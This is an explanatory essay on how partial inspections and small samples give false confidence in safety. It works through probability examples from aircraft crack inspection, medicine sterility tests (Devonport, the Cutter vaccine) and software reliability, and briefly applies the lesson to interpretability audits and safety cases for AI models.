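# How partial inspection creates false confidence in safety: aviation, medicines, nuclear power and interpretability audits of AI

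## What a partial inspection can and cannot show

Manufacturers and regulators inspect aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants before anyone relies on them, but nearly all of these inspections are partial. Inspectors check only some of the places where a defect could be, using methods that detect only some kinds of defect. The standards for medicines state these limits with unusual frankness. In *71 Sterility Tests*, the United States Pharmacopeia's standard for products that must be free of microbes, a pass means only that the laboratory found "no contaminating microorganism" in the items it examined, under the conditions of the test. The Japanese standard gives the same warning in almost the same words. EMEA (2008), the European Union's medicines agency, published the Japanese text with a note that the test matches the European and American ones.

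The American text goes further and says the procedures "are not by themselves designed to ensure that a batch of product is sterile". A passed test gives the manufacturer some evidence, but it falls well short of showing that the batch is sterile. That assurance comes mainly from validation, which means showing in advance that the sterilising process or the germ-free filling line works.

According to guidance on sterility testing from the Therapeutic Goods Administration, Australia's medicines regulator, a laboratory could detect contamination with absolute certainty only by examining every item in the batch, using culture media (nutrient broths used to grow microbes) that could support every possible contaminant. A test can therefore miss a microbe because it is in a vial that nobody opened or because it doesn't grow in the media.

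### Terms

An *inspection* is any examination of a product, system or record for defects, including tests and audits. A *clean result* is a report that an inspection found no defects in what was examined. A *clearance* is a decision, based on an inspection, to release, certify or keep operating something. An inspector can report a clean result scrupulously but have no say in the clearance.

Suppose a mechanic checks 100 of the 400 rivet holes in a wing panel for a crack. *Coverage* is the share the inspection examined of all the places or ways a defect could exist, which here is 25%. *Detection probability* is the chance that the inspection reports a defect within what it examined. Say the mechanic's instrument shows a crack 70% of the time when it passes over one. Multiplying the two gives roughly the *finding probability*, the chance that the inspection would have found the defect if it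 existed. Here that is 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175, or 17.5%.

An inspection has to cover the ways something can fail as well as the places where it can fail. A mechanic who runs a crack detector over all 400 holes has checked every place where a crack could start but has not checked for corrosion.

An *interpretability audit* examines an AI model's internal workings, not just its outputs, to judge whether the model is safe. The language models behind chatbots consist of billions of numbers that an automatic training process adjusts, and no programmer wrote down what each number is for. When a model reads a prompt, it computes many other numbers on the way to an answer. Auditors search this internal activity for *features*, which are patterns that researchers have linked to a recognisable concept, such as deception or a particular poison, and try to work out whether the model is using them in a worrying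 way. These audits are attractive because a model might behave well in every test and still have a dangerous tendency. But an audit is also a partial inspection, because auditors look at only some of the activity, on some prompts, with tools that can give misleading results.

### Weak inspections and false assurance

A weak inspection need not do any harm if people interpret the result correctly. Suppose the mechanic checks the 100 holes and finds no cracks. The airline's engineers correctly conclude that the panel is slightly less likely to be cracked than they had thought, and they keep their other safeguards. But an engineer who takes the clean result to mean that the panel has no cracks, and so puts off the next check, has *false assurance*, which is confidence in safety that rises further than the inspection's evidence warrants.

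Even a harmless inspection is seldom free. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, examined the writing of *safety cases*, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They point out that a safety case costs money at the very least, probably taken from some other safety activity. On their most pessimistic reading, it brings no benefit but still seems valuable to engineers. They complain that hardly anyone has tested whether safety cases work, though they do not conclude that safety cases fail. They extend this complaint to most safety activities, because the effects of such work are very hard to measure. An inspection of unknown value could likewise take money from other safety work and seem valuable without bringing any benefit.

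Rae and Alexander (2017) named the general phenomenon "probative blindness" in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*. "Probative" means tending to prove, and the term describes how safety activities may provide assurance of safety even where it is unwarranted. Rae and Alexander see this in hindsight, when accidents are analysed, and also in daily safety work where no accident has happened. They want people to be able to investigate how much their current safety activities prove.

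Under that definition, confidence can be false even when the system is safe. The panel may be sound, but the engineer who is sure of it after checking a quarter of the holes has more confidence than the check supports. In *Reducing Our Ignorance*, Holloway and Johnson make the same distinction for software. They argue that a system on which lives depend should be safe, and that its designers, operators and regulators should also know that it is safe. A system that is safe by luck meets only the first requirement, because the second depends on evidence.

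The definition of probative blindness does not require anyone to be careless or biased, which sets it apart from an earlier use of the phrase. In *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2014) described a talk by the computer scientist John McDermid on "probative blindness" as being about people who ignore contrary evidence or do not seek it. That is a real problem, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, among the weaknesses of current safety-case practice. Telling people to keep an open mind would cure the bias, but a mechanic who badly wants to find cracks will still produce unwarranted assurance if the instrument cannot detect them.

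Some safety paperwork can serve its purpose even if hardly anyone believes it. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, observe that some written safety documents serve to get work past an organisational block, such as a contractual requirement, so that it can start. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, argue more broadly that safety work is primarily a performance, and that preventing injury is only part of its purpose. If they are right, the people who sign a clearance may have no false confidence in it, because they needed a clean result to satisfy the procedure. The false confidence may instead arise in a regulator or a passenger who takes the signature as evidence.

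It is fair to ask how firmly any of this is established, and Rae, one of its originators, has given reasons for asking. *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad, 2020) calls accidents the "most interesting and least useful objects of investigation". Accidents are rare and complex, investigators have already filtered the facts before researchers see them, and each accident can be interpreted in too many ways to refute a theory. Rae and Alexander's account of probative blindness draws partly on historical instances. It therefore seems safest to treat the term as describing something that can happen, and to judge how often it happens from measured miss rates, where they exist.

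### The chance of a defect after a clean result

We can calculate how much assurance a clean result warrants. Let *p* be the chance, before the inspection, that the product has a defect, and let *q* be the finding probability. Assume for now that a sound product always gets a clean result.

A clean result can then come about in two ways. Either the product has a defect and the inspection misses it, which has a chance of p(1 − q), or the product has no defect, which has a chance of 1 − p. Together these come to p(1 − q) + (1 − p), which simplifies to 1 − pq. The share of clean results that hide a defect is the first chance divided by the total:

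chance of a defect after a clean result = p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

If one panel in ten in the wing panel example has a crack, p is 10%, and 1,000 of every 10,000 panels are cracked. With a finding probability of 17.5%, mechanics find 175 of those and miss 825. The 9,000 sound panels all come back clean, which makes 9,825 clean results, 825 of them from cracked panels. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a panel is cracked from 10% to 8.4%.

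If the mechanics instead check all 400 holes with the same instrument, they find 700 of the 1,000 cracked panels. The other 300 are among the 9,300 panels with clean results, so each of those panels has a 3.2% chance of being cracked.

These figures measure false assurance. After the check of 100 holes, an engineer who estimates the chance of a crack at 8.4% has no false assurance. One who estimates it at 3.2% has treated a check of a quarter of the holes as a check of them all. One who estimates it at zero has made a further mistake, because even a check of every hole would not justify that estimate.

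This is easier to calculate in odds, because a clean result multiplies the odds of a defect by 1 − q, whatever they were beforehand. The panel's odds of a defect started at 1 to 9, and the partial check lowered them to 0.825 to 9. People who disagree about how dangerous a system was to begin with, as people do about AI models, can still agree on the factor by which a clean result should change their odds if they agree on q.

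| Chance of a defect before inspection | After a clean result, q = 17.5% | After a clean result, q = 70% | After a clean result, q = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 8.4% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 45% | 23% | 1% |

A product that starts at 1% and gets the poor inspection ends up safer than one that starts at 10% and gets the much better inspection at 70%. The pharmacopoeia prefers validation for this reason, since a sound sterilising process lowers p for every vial, including the ones nobody opens. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) similarly argues that aircraft systems are safe to deploy because engineers made decisions throughout development that reduced the chance of harm. The absence of a crash during testing is one of many items in the argument for an aircraft's safety.

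Feakins and colleagues criticise much of the work on safety cases for advanced AI for presenting a system as safe to release because the developer cannot find issues with it at that point, while offering comparatively little about the decisions that came before. They warn that the result could be "paper safety", a confirmatory exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion, though they also credit the work's testing methods with considerable rigour. A developer who argues this way relies almost entirely on q in the formula, which would be defensible if q were known and high.

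The demands on q grow quickly as the target gets stricter. Reducing a 10% chance of a defect to 1% requires a q of about 91%. Reducing it to 0.1% requires a q of just over 99%, so the inspection must miss fewer than one defect in a hundred. Some requirements are stricter still. *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) notes that for some systems, successful operation before deployment cannot provide enough evidence that the system meets its requirements.

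Multiplying coverage by detection probability assumes that a crack is as likely to be in a hole the mechanic skipped as in one the mechanic checked. A mechanic can truthfully report checking 25% of the holes however they were chosen, but the choice affects how much a clean result reduces the estimated risk. Mechanics who know where stress concentrates can do much better than the formula assumes. If 80% of cracks occur in the quarter they check, q rises to 56% and a clean result leaves a 4.7% chance of a crack. If they check the quarter that is easiest to reach and only 10% of cracks occur there, q drops to 7% and a clean result leaves a 9.4% chance, so the inspection provides little reassurance.

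False alarms also make a clean result less informative. If the instrument flags some sound panels, fewer sound panels come back clean, so cracked panels make up a larger share of those that do. If it flags 17.5% of sound panels and 17.5% of cracked ones, the chance of a crack after a clean result is 10%, the same as before the inspection.

Safety cases often don't show how much was tested or how likely the tests were to detect a problem. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) observes that they generally make yes-or-no claims, such as that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, which leaves decision-makers to work out how much confidence the claim deserves. It proposes checking that the argument is logically complete and expressing belief in the main claim as a probability, which would also help a developer see which doubts matter most. Feakins and colleagues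 found one published framework in which the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Such an argument would have had to address which attacks the testers tried and how likely they were to notice a capability that was there.

In practice, q is often unknown. Holloway and Johnson asked how much confidence one should have in software because it satisfies a given safety standard. They thought that, for any particular standard, one could probably find respected experts who would answer "None at all" and equally respected experts who would answer "Beyond a reasonable doubt". That is close to a disagreement over whether q is zero or one. They recommended retrospective studies to measure how well existing methods and standards had worked in use.

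### Inspecting again

An engineer who finds a detection probability of 70% too low can repeat the inspection. With full coverage, one mechanic misses 30% of cracks. If a second mechanic misses 30% for unrelated reasons, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of cracks. After six such inspections, the share missed every time is 0.3⁶, about 0.07%, and a panel with six clean results has roughly one chance in 12,000 of containing a crack.

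The multiplication is valid only if the misses are independent, meaning that when one mechanic misses a crack, the next is no more likely to miss it. Misses caused by momentary lapses of attention may be independent. But suppose all six mechanics use the same instrument, which misses the 30% of cracks that are too short for it to register. Six inspections then miss the same 30% as one, and the chance of a crack stays at 3.2%. A reader who does not know about the instrument will still find six clean results far more convincing than one.

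Most real cases presumably lie in between, and the cracks that every pass misses soon make up most of the misses. Suppose that one crack in ten is invisible to the instrument, that ordinary lapses account for the other misses, and that a single pass finds 70% of cracks. By the third pass the miss rate is down to 11%, but it can never fall below 10%, however many mechanics the airline sends. After six passes it is nearly 140 times what it would be if the passes were independent.

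Repeated inspections of the same holes all miss any cracks elsewhere. Six independent passes over the same 100 holes will find practically every crack in those holes, but the panel will still have a 7.7% chance of containing a crack, compared with 8.4% after one pass. Four passes, each over a different 100 holes, lower that chance to 3.2% with two-thirds of the work.

The same reasoning applies to second opinions. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, note that safety analysts give more weight to a combination of expert judgements than to one expert's, and that using several opinions makes people more confident in the analysis. They then ask whether that confidence is justified. By the arithmetic above, that depends on why experts go wrong. Five specialists who trained on the same cases and read the same file can easily make the same mistake, in which case their agreement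 adds little to the first opinion.

Repeating an inspection can even make it worse if the rule for combining the results is bad. According to the Therapeutic Goods Administration, the British and European sterility tests before 1998 allowed a laboratory that found contamination to test again, in case the operator had introduced it. The regulator gives the example of a laboratory that samples ten items from a batch in which 5% are contaminated. The sample has a 40% chance of including a contaminated item. If the batch fails only when a second sample of ten also includes one, its chance of failing is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Retesting therefore raises the contaminated batch's chance of passing from 60% to 84%, even if the test detects every contaminated item it examines, because only batches that fail the first test are tested again.

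### How a clean result misleads

The simplest way a clean result can mislead is that the sample did not contain the defect, as can happen when technicians judge thousands of vials from a few. The inspector may also look at the defect and fail to recognize it, in which case coverage was complete but detection failed. A thorough inspection can check the wrong property, or cover only the parts that changed since the last approval, so that q is high for many defects but zero for the one that causes the accident. The company under inspection may also control the evidence. When someone with an interest in the outcome decides what the inspector sees, coverage is no longer a matter of chance, and the formula will understate the risk if it uses the stated coverage. Finally, an inspection that everyone involved knew to be incomplete can become permission to operate if people lose track of its limits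 between the inspector's report and the signed clearance.

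## Judging a whole batch from a sample

A laboratory has to open a vial to test whether its contents are sterile, and the vial can't be given to a patient afterwards. *Addressing Limitations of Sterility Testing* (BioPharm International, 2022) points out that testing the whole batch would leave nothing to sell. Manufacturers therefore test a few units and release the rest if those pass.

### The sterility test

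For injectable medicines, the number of containers in the test depends on the size of the batch. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) uses the same schedule as the British, European and American pharmacopoeias. The manufacturer tests 10% or four containers, whichever is more, from a batch of up to 100; ten from a batch of 101 to 500; and 2% or 20, whichever is fewer, from a larger batch. Because the sample never exceeds 20, a manufacturer tests the same number of vials from a batch of 100,000 as from a batch of 1,000.

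The United States Pharmacopeia (USP) prefers a method that uses a filter. A technician passes the contents of each container through a membrane with pores no wider than 0.45 micrometres, which trap any microbes. If the medicine kills microbes, the technician rinses it off the membrane. The technician then puts half of the membrane in a broth meant mainly for bacteria that live without oxygen, and the other half in a cooler broth that suits fungi and oxygen-breathing bacteria. The laboratory incubates both broths for at least 14 days while technicians check them for cloudiness, the visible sign of growth.

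The laboratory also has to show that the test can detect microbes. It adds no more than 100 live microbes of a known species to the broth, once without the medicine and once with it. If they fail to grow, either the broth is poor or the medicine is suppressing them, and a clear broth would not be evidence that the medicine is sterile. The check uses six species, so it gives only indirect evidence about any others.

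If both broths stay clear, the batch complies, and the manufacturer can release it once the rest of its paperwork is in order. If something grows, the batch fails unless the laboratory can clearly show that the test was invalid for a reason unrelated to the medicine. If it can, it repeats the test on the same number of units. Skilled operators rarely cause false alarms. According to the TGA's figures, they can keep accidental contamination down to one control sample in 5,000.

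### How much 20 clean units can show

Suppose that a share *d* of the units in a batch is contaminated, and that the test detects every contaminated unit it examines. A unit picked at random is clean with a chance of 1 − d. The batch passes only if all *n* units in the sample are clean:

chance that the batch passes = (1 − d)ⁿ

With 20 units and 1% contamination, that is 0.99²⁰, or 81.8%.

| Share of units contaminated | Passes with 10 units tested | Passes with 20 units tested | Passes with 100 units tested |
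|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 90.5% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 81.8% | 36.6% |
| 5% | 59.9% | 35.8% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 34.9% | 12.2% | under 0.01% |

The US Food and Drug Administration warned in its 2004 guidance, quoted in American Pharmaceutical Review's *How Much Sterility Assurance is Enough?*, that a lot of 10,000 units with 0.1% contamination has a 98% chance of passing a sterility test of 20 units. Such a lot contains ten contaminated units, any of which could be injected into a patient.

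The formula does not include batch size. Batch size matters a little when the sample is a large part of the batch, but testing 20 vials from a batch of 10,000 is almost exactly as informative as testing 20 from a batch of a million. The number of vials a manufacturer tested is therefore more useful than a percentage such as "2% of the batch".

The finding probability from the previous section is one minus the batch's chance of passing. At 1% contamination it is 18.2%, about the same as for the mechanic who checked a quarter of the rivet holes with a mediocre instrument. The laboratory in this example has a perfect instrument, but its small sample keeps the probability low.

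The same formula shows how much contamination a clean result rules out. Statisticians usually reject any value of d that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − d)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a d of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. This is the *rule of three*: if n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 20 units the rule gives 15%, and the exact calculation gives 13.9%. A passed sterility test on 20 units therefore rules out only contamination rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence.

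That limit does not mean that 14% of the batch is probably contaminated, or that there is a 95% chance that less than 14% is. Most batches that pass are presumably far cleaner, but the evidence for this is what the manufacturer knows about the process. The test alone would need about 300 clean units to rule out contamination above 1%, about 3,000 to rule out contamination above 0.1%, and three million to rule out one contaminated unit in a million. Most batches contain fewer than three million units, so manufacturers rely on validation to support claims about rates that low.

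### Devonport

The formula assumes that every unit has the same chance of being sampled. That appears to have been badly wrong for a batch made by the British drug company Evans Medical in 1971. According to *Bacillus cereus*, by the bacteriologist Hugh Pennington, the firm prepared 660 bottles of dextrose solution, a sugar drip for hospital patients, on 6 April. It heated them in an autoclave, which sterilises with pressurised steam, but the lower trays did not get hot enough. The bottles at the top, where the testing was done, were fine.

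The Science Museum's *Remembering the Devonport Incident 50 years on* gives the same explanation: staff tested bottles only from the top shelf, found nothing wrong, and issued the whole batch. Both accounts are later retellings and neither gives a source for where the tested bottles stood, so that detail is less certain than the rest. The museum has two bottles from the batch, one safe and one contaminated. Enough heat dulls the aluminium cap, but the contaminated bottle's cap is still shiny.

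Problems with the autoclave had gone on for some time. *Documentation and Records* (Patel and Chotai, 2011) describes poor maintenance and operators who regularly departed from the written instructions, often to compensate for faulty equipment. The operators had passed on one change to the procedure only by word of mouth.

Bottles from the lower shelf reached Devonport Hospital in Plymouth eleven months later, so the surviving bacteria had plenty of time to multiply. Meers, Calder and colleagues (1973), in *Intravenous Infusion of Contaminated Dextrose Solution*, grew three of the organisms in the same kind of fluid at room temperature. Some reached about ten million per millilitre within three weeks, then declined slowly to between 10,000 and 100,000 after eleven months. These final counts agreed well with those in contaminated bottles of the same age.

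Five patients who had received the fluid died between 29 February and 2 March 1972. Meers and colleagues attributed at least four of the deaths to acute endotoxic shock, a collapse caused by toxins from the bacteria. According to Hansard (1972), the official record of the British Parliament, the hospital's own doctors linked the deaths when they noticed that all five patients had been given dextrose from the same sub-batch.

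Hospitals recovered 155 bottles, and about a third were contaminated. Some 511 bottles were missing. David Owen, a Plymouth MP, told the Commons that if a third of those were contaminated too, hospitals might already have used 170 contaminated bottles without anyone knowing. Keith Joseph, the minister responsible, replied that the other bottles had probably been used with no ill effects, according to Hansard for 12 July.

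With a third of the batch contaminated, a random sample should easily have caught the problem. Today's schedule would call for testing about 13 of the 660 bottles. If the test always detects contamination when it is present, the chance that 13 random bottles would all be clean is (2/3)¹³, or 0.5%. But if every tested bottle came from the top, there was no chance of finding the contamination. Testing 20 bottles from the top, or even every bottle on the top shelf, would not have helped. A report that gave only the number of bottles tested would not show whether they were chosen at random or all came from the top.

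The government appointed a committee under the barrister C. M. Clothier, which reported that July. It traced the fundamental cause to "human failings at Evans Medical, ranging from simple carelessness to poor management". It also complained that too many people thought sterilising fluids was easy work for unskilled staff with little supervision. When MPs pressed Joseph for more inspection, he agreed to some, but said that an inspection system "must be part, but only part, of our safety measures".

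### Choosing where to look

A manufacturer who knows where the steriliser works worst can learn more by testing units from there than by testing a random sample, just as the mechanics could by checking where stress concentrates. At Devonport, one bottle from the bottom tray would have been more informative than any number from the top. The TGA now tells manufacturers to draw units from various parts of the steriliser load, including the place hardest for the steam or other sterilising agent to reach. It also wants each load tested separately, because a fault in one heating cycle may not affect the next.

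Hospital pharmacies that made their own fluids tried similar ideas. Rycroft and Moon (1975), in *An 'in-production' method for testing the sterility of infusion fluids*, added powdered broth to some bottles before sterilising and moved these bottles around the autoclave from batch to batch, so that over time they covered every part of it. They acknowledged that the sampling error was still large.

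A laboratory in Newcastle tested the spots where sterilization was most likely to fail. Selkon, Sisson and Ingham (1979), in *The use of spore strips for monitoring the sterilization of bottled fluids*, put bottles containing heat-resistant bacterial spores in the coolest parts of four autoclaves. If the spores survived, the cycle had failed. Spores survived in 56 of 1,027 cycles over 14 months, and the team traced these failures to five separate episodes. In one, the temperature recorder read 2 °C too high, so two autoclaves that seemed to be holding 115 °C were reaching only 113 °C.

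The laboratory also ran ordinary sterility tests on the products of those 56 failed cycles, and only one came back positive. Anyone relying on the sterility test to check the autoclaves would have missed nearly all the failures. The other 55 batches were not necessarily contaminated, since many of the bottles may have held no microbes before they went in, or only ones that even a weak cycle would kill.

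A large sample can also come from the wrong place by accident. In April 1972, weeks after the Devonport deaths, a hospital in Kettering found contamination in dextrose from a different manufacturer, Travenol. Hansard for 24 May records that a public laboratory found organisms in two of 48 bottles from the affected batch, while the manufacturer tested more than 500 bottles and found nothing wrong. By the rule of three, 500 clean bottles put the contamination rate below 0.6%.

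But if two contaminated bottles had been scattered at random among about 550, the chance that both would be among the hospital's 48 would have been under 1%. It is more likely that the two groups of bottles differed in some way. Joseph suggested that a single bottle or cap had developed a minute flaw before or after it left the factory, but investigators had not established the source. If the damage happened after the bottles left the factory, even testing every bottle still there could not have found it.

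### The Cutter vaccine

In April 1955 the United States licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, which manufacturers made by killing poliovirus with formaldehyde. They tested samples of each batch for surviving virus. Technicians added vaccine to cultures of monkey kidney cells, which live virus would destroy, and injected it into monkeys to see whether they became paralysed. Cutter Laboratories in California released batches that had passed these tests but contained live virus.

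According to Paul Offit's *The Cutter Incident, 50 Years Later* (2005), the two contaminated production pools contained 120,000 doses. About 40,000 of the children who received them developed mild polio, 51 were permanently paralysed and five died. The virus also spread to their families and neighbours, paralysing another 113 people and killing five.

The manufacturing method depended on extrapolation. Salk had found that formaldehyde killed the virus at a steady rate, with each day cutting the remaining amount by the same factor. A manufacturer could measure the early decline, while there was still enough virus to count, and project when practically none would remain. At Cutter, clumps of cell debris seem to have shielded some of the virus from the formaldehyde, and the last of it died much more slowly than projected. By then the virus was too scarce to count, so only the safety tests could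 detect the problem.

If live particles are scattered at random through a liquid, with an average of *c* per litre, the chance that a sample of *v* litres contains none is e^(−cv). If a vaccine has an average of one live particle per litre, a half-litre sample has a 61% chance of containing none, but 100,000 doses of one millilitre each would contain about 100 live particles in total. If the particles clump together, a sample is even more likely to miss them, because they are in fewer places.

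But small samples cannot be the whole explanation. If 40,000 children fell ill from 120,000 doses, roughly one dose in three must have contained live virus. At that rate, the chance of finding no live virus in 20 random doses is about 0.03%. Either the samples differed from the vaccine that children received, or the cells and monkeys often failed to react to the virus. Investigators at the time concluded that the tests were not sensitive enough, and the government tightened them before vaccination resumed.

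Cutter had also thrown away earlier batches after finding live virus in them. The chance of a defect was therefore high before the test, which made a clean result less reassuring. Under the rules, a batch that passed counted as safe even if earlier ones had failed.

### Software that must almost never fail

Testing software is a form of sampling too. Engineers run a program for some hours or on some inputs, and use the results to judge how it will behave on the rest. This works well for modest requirements. To show that a shutdown system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, engineers need about 3,000 realistic tests without a failure, by the rule of three, and they can often run that many.

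The standard in aviation is much stricter. Regulators usually interpret the requirement for the most critical aircraft systems as less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. Showing that by testing would take about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running in parallel, it would take more than three centuries. The test hours would also have to resemble real flights, because testing only calm cruising is the same mistake as sampling only the top shelf.

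In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli looked for ways round this. One option was to measure how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, then extrapolate to later failure rates. This too would need an impossible amount of testing for such a low target failure rate. Another was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and combine their outputs by vote. If the versions failed independently, three mediocre programs could form a very reliable system. But experiments had shown that separately written versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and testing whether a particular set was independent enough would take as long as testing the system itself.

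Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* using Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with each hour of testing. If an assessor starts with almost no opinion, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another t hours is only about 50%. A program that has run for a year without failing therefore has about even odds of lasting a second year. A few thousand hours of testing can support belief in a billion hours without failure only if the assessor was nearly convinced before the testing started.

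Engineers already have some opinion of a program's reliability before they test it, because they have designed it carefully, reviewed it and perhaps proved mathematically that parts of it match their specification. Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo (2013), in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions*, explored one way to use such evidence. They considered the probability that the software has no relevant faults and so will never fail, however long it runs.

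Suppose there is a 90% chance that the software has no fault. If it does have a fault, let *x* be its chance of surviving t hours. The chance that the software passes a test of t hours is 0.9 + 0.1x, and the chance that it passes and then fails within the next t hours is 0.1x(1 − x). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of a failure in the next t hours after a clean test. This is at most about 2.6% for any x, compared with 50% for the assessor who started with no opinion.

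Most of that improvement comes from the 90%. Over a period ten times as long as the test, the worst case rises to 7.3%, not far below the 10% the assessor would have given with no testing. The argument therefore depends on whether anyone can justify the 90%. A proof covers only what is in the specification, which can be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini had doubted that expert judgement could support such strong claims, and there is still no large body of software with known faults to check such judgements against.

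Operation after release can supply some of the missing hours. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) examines how an operator might begin with modest confidence and build on it as safe operation accumulates. This approach suits a product that can start with a small fleet, but it is slow for a target of one failure in a billion hours. Even 10,000 airliners flying 3,000 hours a year each would need a century to reach three billion hours. During that time, their passengers would be exposed to the risk that the test was meant to rule out.

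## Looking at a defect and missing it

The figures for vials were based on the assumption that the laboratory detects every contaminated vial it tests. Inspectors who search metal for cracks can't make the same assumption. They may examine a cracked area and still pass the part as sound, because the method gave no signal or because they did not recognise the signal.

### Dye and sound

*United Airlines Flight 232* (1990), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes dye penetrant inspection as the aviation industry's accepted way to find surface cracks in nonmagnetic metals such as titanium. The inspector coats the part with a thin oil containing a fluorescent dye, and the oil seeps into any cracks. The inspector then removes the oil left on the surface and applies a developer, which draws the trapped oil back out like blotting paper. Under ultraviolet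 light, a crack shows up as a glowing line.

Fluorescent penetrant inspection cannot find a crack that does not reach the surface. It can also miss a surface crack if dirt blocks the opening or the surrounding metal squeezes it shut. Even when the dye gets in, an inspector has to look at the glowing line and recognise it as a crack.

Ultrasonic inspection can find cracks inside the metal. The inspector moves a probe over the surface, sending in pulses of high-frequency sound, and watches a screen for echoes. Heasler and Doctor (1996), in *Piping Inspection Round Robin*, explain why some cracks return only weak echoes. If the two faces of a crack press tightly together, they touch in places and some of the sound passes straight through. If the crack is on the far side of a weld from the probe, the coarse grains of the weld metal scatter the sound as it passes through.

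Harmless features such as the uneven underside of a weld also produce echoes, so the inspector has to judge which echoes come from cracks. Many procedures let inspectors ignore any echo below a set strength. This saves time but also discards faint echoes from real cracks.

### Detection and crack size

The examples with rivet holes gave the mechanic's instrument a single detection probability of 70%. For real instruments the figure depends heavily on the size of the crack. A *probability-of-detection curve* plots the share of cracks that inspectors find against crack size. It usually has an S shape, rising from near zero for tiny cracks towards 100% for large ones. One common formula for it is the log-logistic curve:

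chance of detecting a crack of size a = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ln a − ln m)/s))

Here *m* is the crack size that inspectors find half the time. The spread, *s*, is large if detection improves only slowly as cracks get bigger. Setting the chance of detection to 90% and solving for *a* gives a = m × 9ˢ. If inspectors find 2 mm cracks half the time and the spread is 0.5, the size they find 90% of the time is 2 × 9^0.5 = 2 × 3 = 6 mm.

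On the same curve, inspectors find 20% of 1 mm cracks but reach 99% only for cracks about 20 mm long. A workshop that has found plenty of 1 mm cracks might think its method is much better than it is. Engineers need to know the largest crack the inspection could plausibly miss, because that crack will keep growing until the next inspection.

Researchers estimate how likely inspectors are to find a crack of a given size by giving them specimens with known cracks. In a small trial, a poor method can do well by luck, so engineers often quote the crack size for which the trial shows, with 95% confidence, that inspectors find at least 90% of cracks. The simplest way to show this is to test many cracks of one size, of which inspectors must find 29 out of 29 or 45 out of 46. Even then, they may miss one in ten cracks of that size. The 95% confidence also covers only luck within the trial and doesn't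 account for differences between the trial and a real workshop.

Inspectors can miss a crack of any size if they don't look at the place where it is. The formula doesn't account for this, so it implies that they will almost certainly find a crack if it is big enough. If the inspector in the example skips the crack's location 5% of the time, the crack size needed for a 90% chance of detection rises from 6 mm to 8.5 mm. If the inspector skips it 10% of the time or more, no crack is big enough to have a 90% chance of detection.

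### United 232

On 19 July 1989 a United Airlines DC-10 was flying from Denver to Chicago when a fan disk in its tail engine, a 370-pound (168 kg) piece of titanium that held the fan blades, broke apart. The debris disabled all three hydraulic systems, which the pilots needed to move the control surfaces. They steered as well as they could with the throttles of the other two engines and reached Sioux City, Iowa, where the aircraft broke up on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 111 died in the accident and another passenger died of injuries a month later.

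The disk turned up in cornfields about three months afterwards. A fatigue crack had started at a tiny cavity on the wall of the disk's central hole, the bore. The metal there contained a hard, brittle spot with too much nitrogen, which had probably formed when the supplier melted the titanium. The crack had grown a little with each flight since early in the disk's life.

General Electric, which made the disk, had inspected it in 1971 with ultrasound and with an acid that reveals irregular metal. The NTSB thought ultrasound might have been unable to detect the brittle spot, because the change from normal metal was too gradual to give a clear echo. The acid would have revealed the flaw if General Electric had applied it to the finished disk. But the company applied it before machining the disk to its final shape, and the cavity most likely formed during the finishing work.

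One of the sister disks had a similar brittle spot and had also passed its ultrasonic inspection in 1971. When General Electric inspected it again after the accident, the echo was barely strong enough to reject the disk. Small cracks may have formed around the spot in the meantime and made it easier to detect.

Mechanics removed the disk from its engine six times in its 17 years of service, and each time an inspector checked it with dye penetrant. United's workshop in San Francisco did five of these inspections and General Electric did the other. None found a defect. The last was in early 1988, 760 flights before the accident. General Electric calculated from crack growth that the crack was almost half an inch (12 mm) long by then. A discoloured patch on the broken surface was about the same length, and the NTSB concluded that it marked the size of the crack at that inspection.

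Chemists also found residue from the dye fluid on the surface of the crack, and ruled out engine oil as the source. The crack had therefore been open enough for the fluid to get in. This was strong evidence against United's suggestion that shot peening, a treatment that strengthens metal by compressing its surface, might have held the crack closed. The NTSB concluded that the inspector could have detected the crack.

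It could not establish why the inspector missed the crack, but it gave several possible reasons. The disk hung from a cable during the inspection, and the inspector may not have turned it to prepare and view the part of the bore behind the cable. Loose developer powder may have fallen from the cable and covered the crack. The inspector may also have looked only quickly at the bore, because it rarely produced a signal, whereas the area around the blade slots often did. Inspectors generally worked alone with little supervision, and the industry had few ways to catch one person's mistake.

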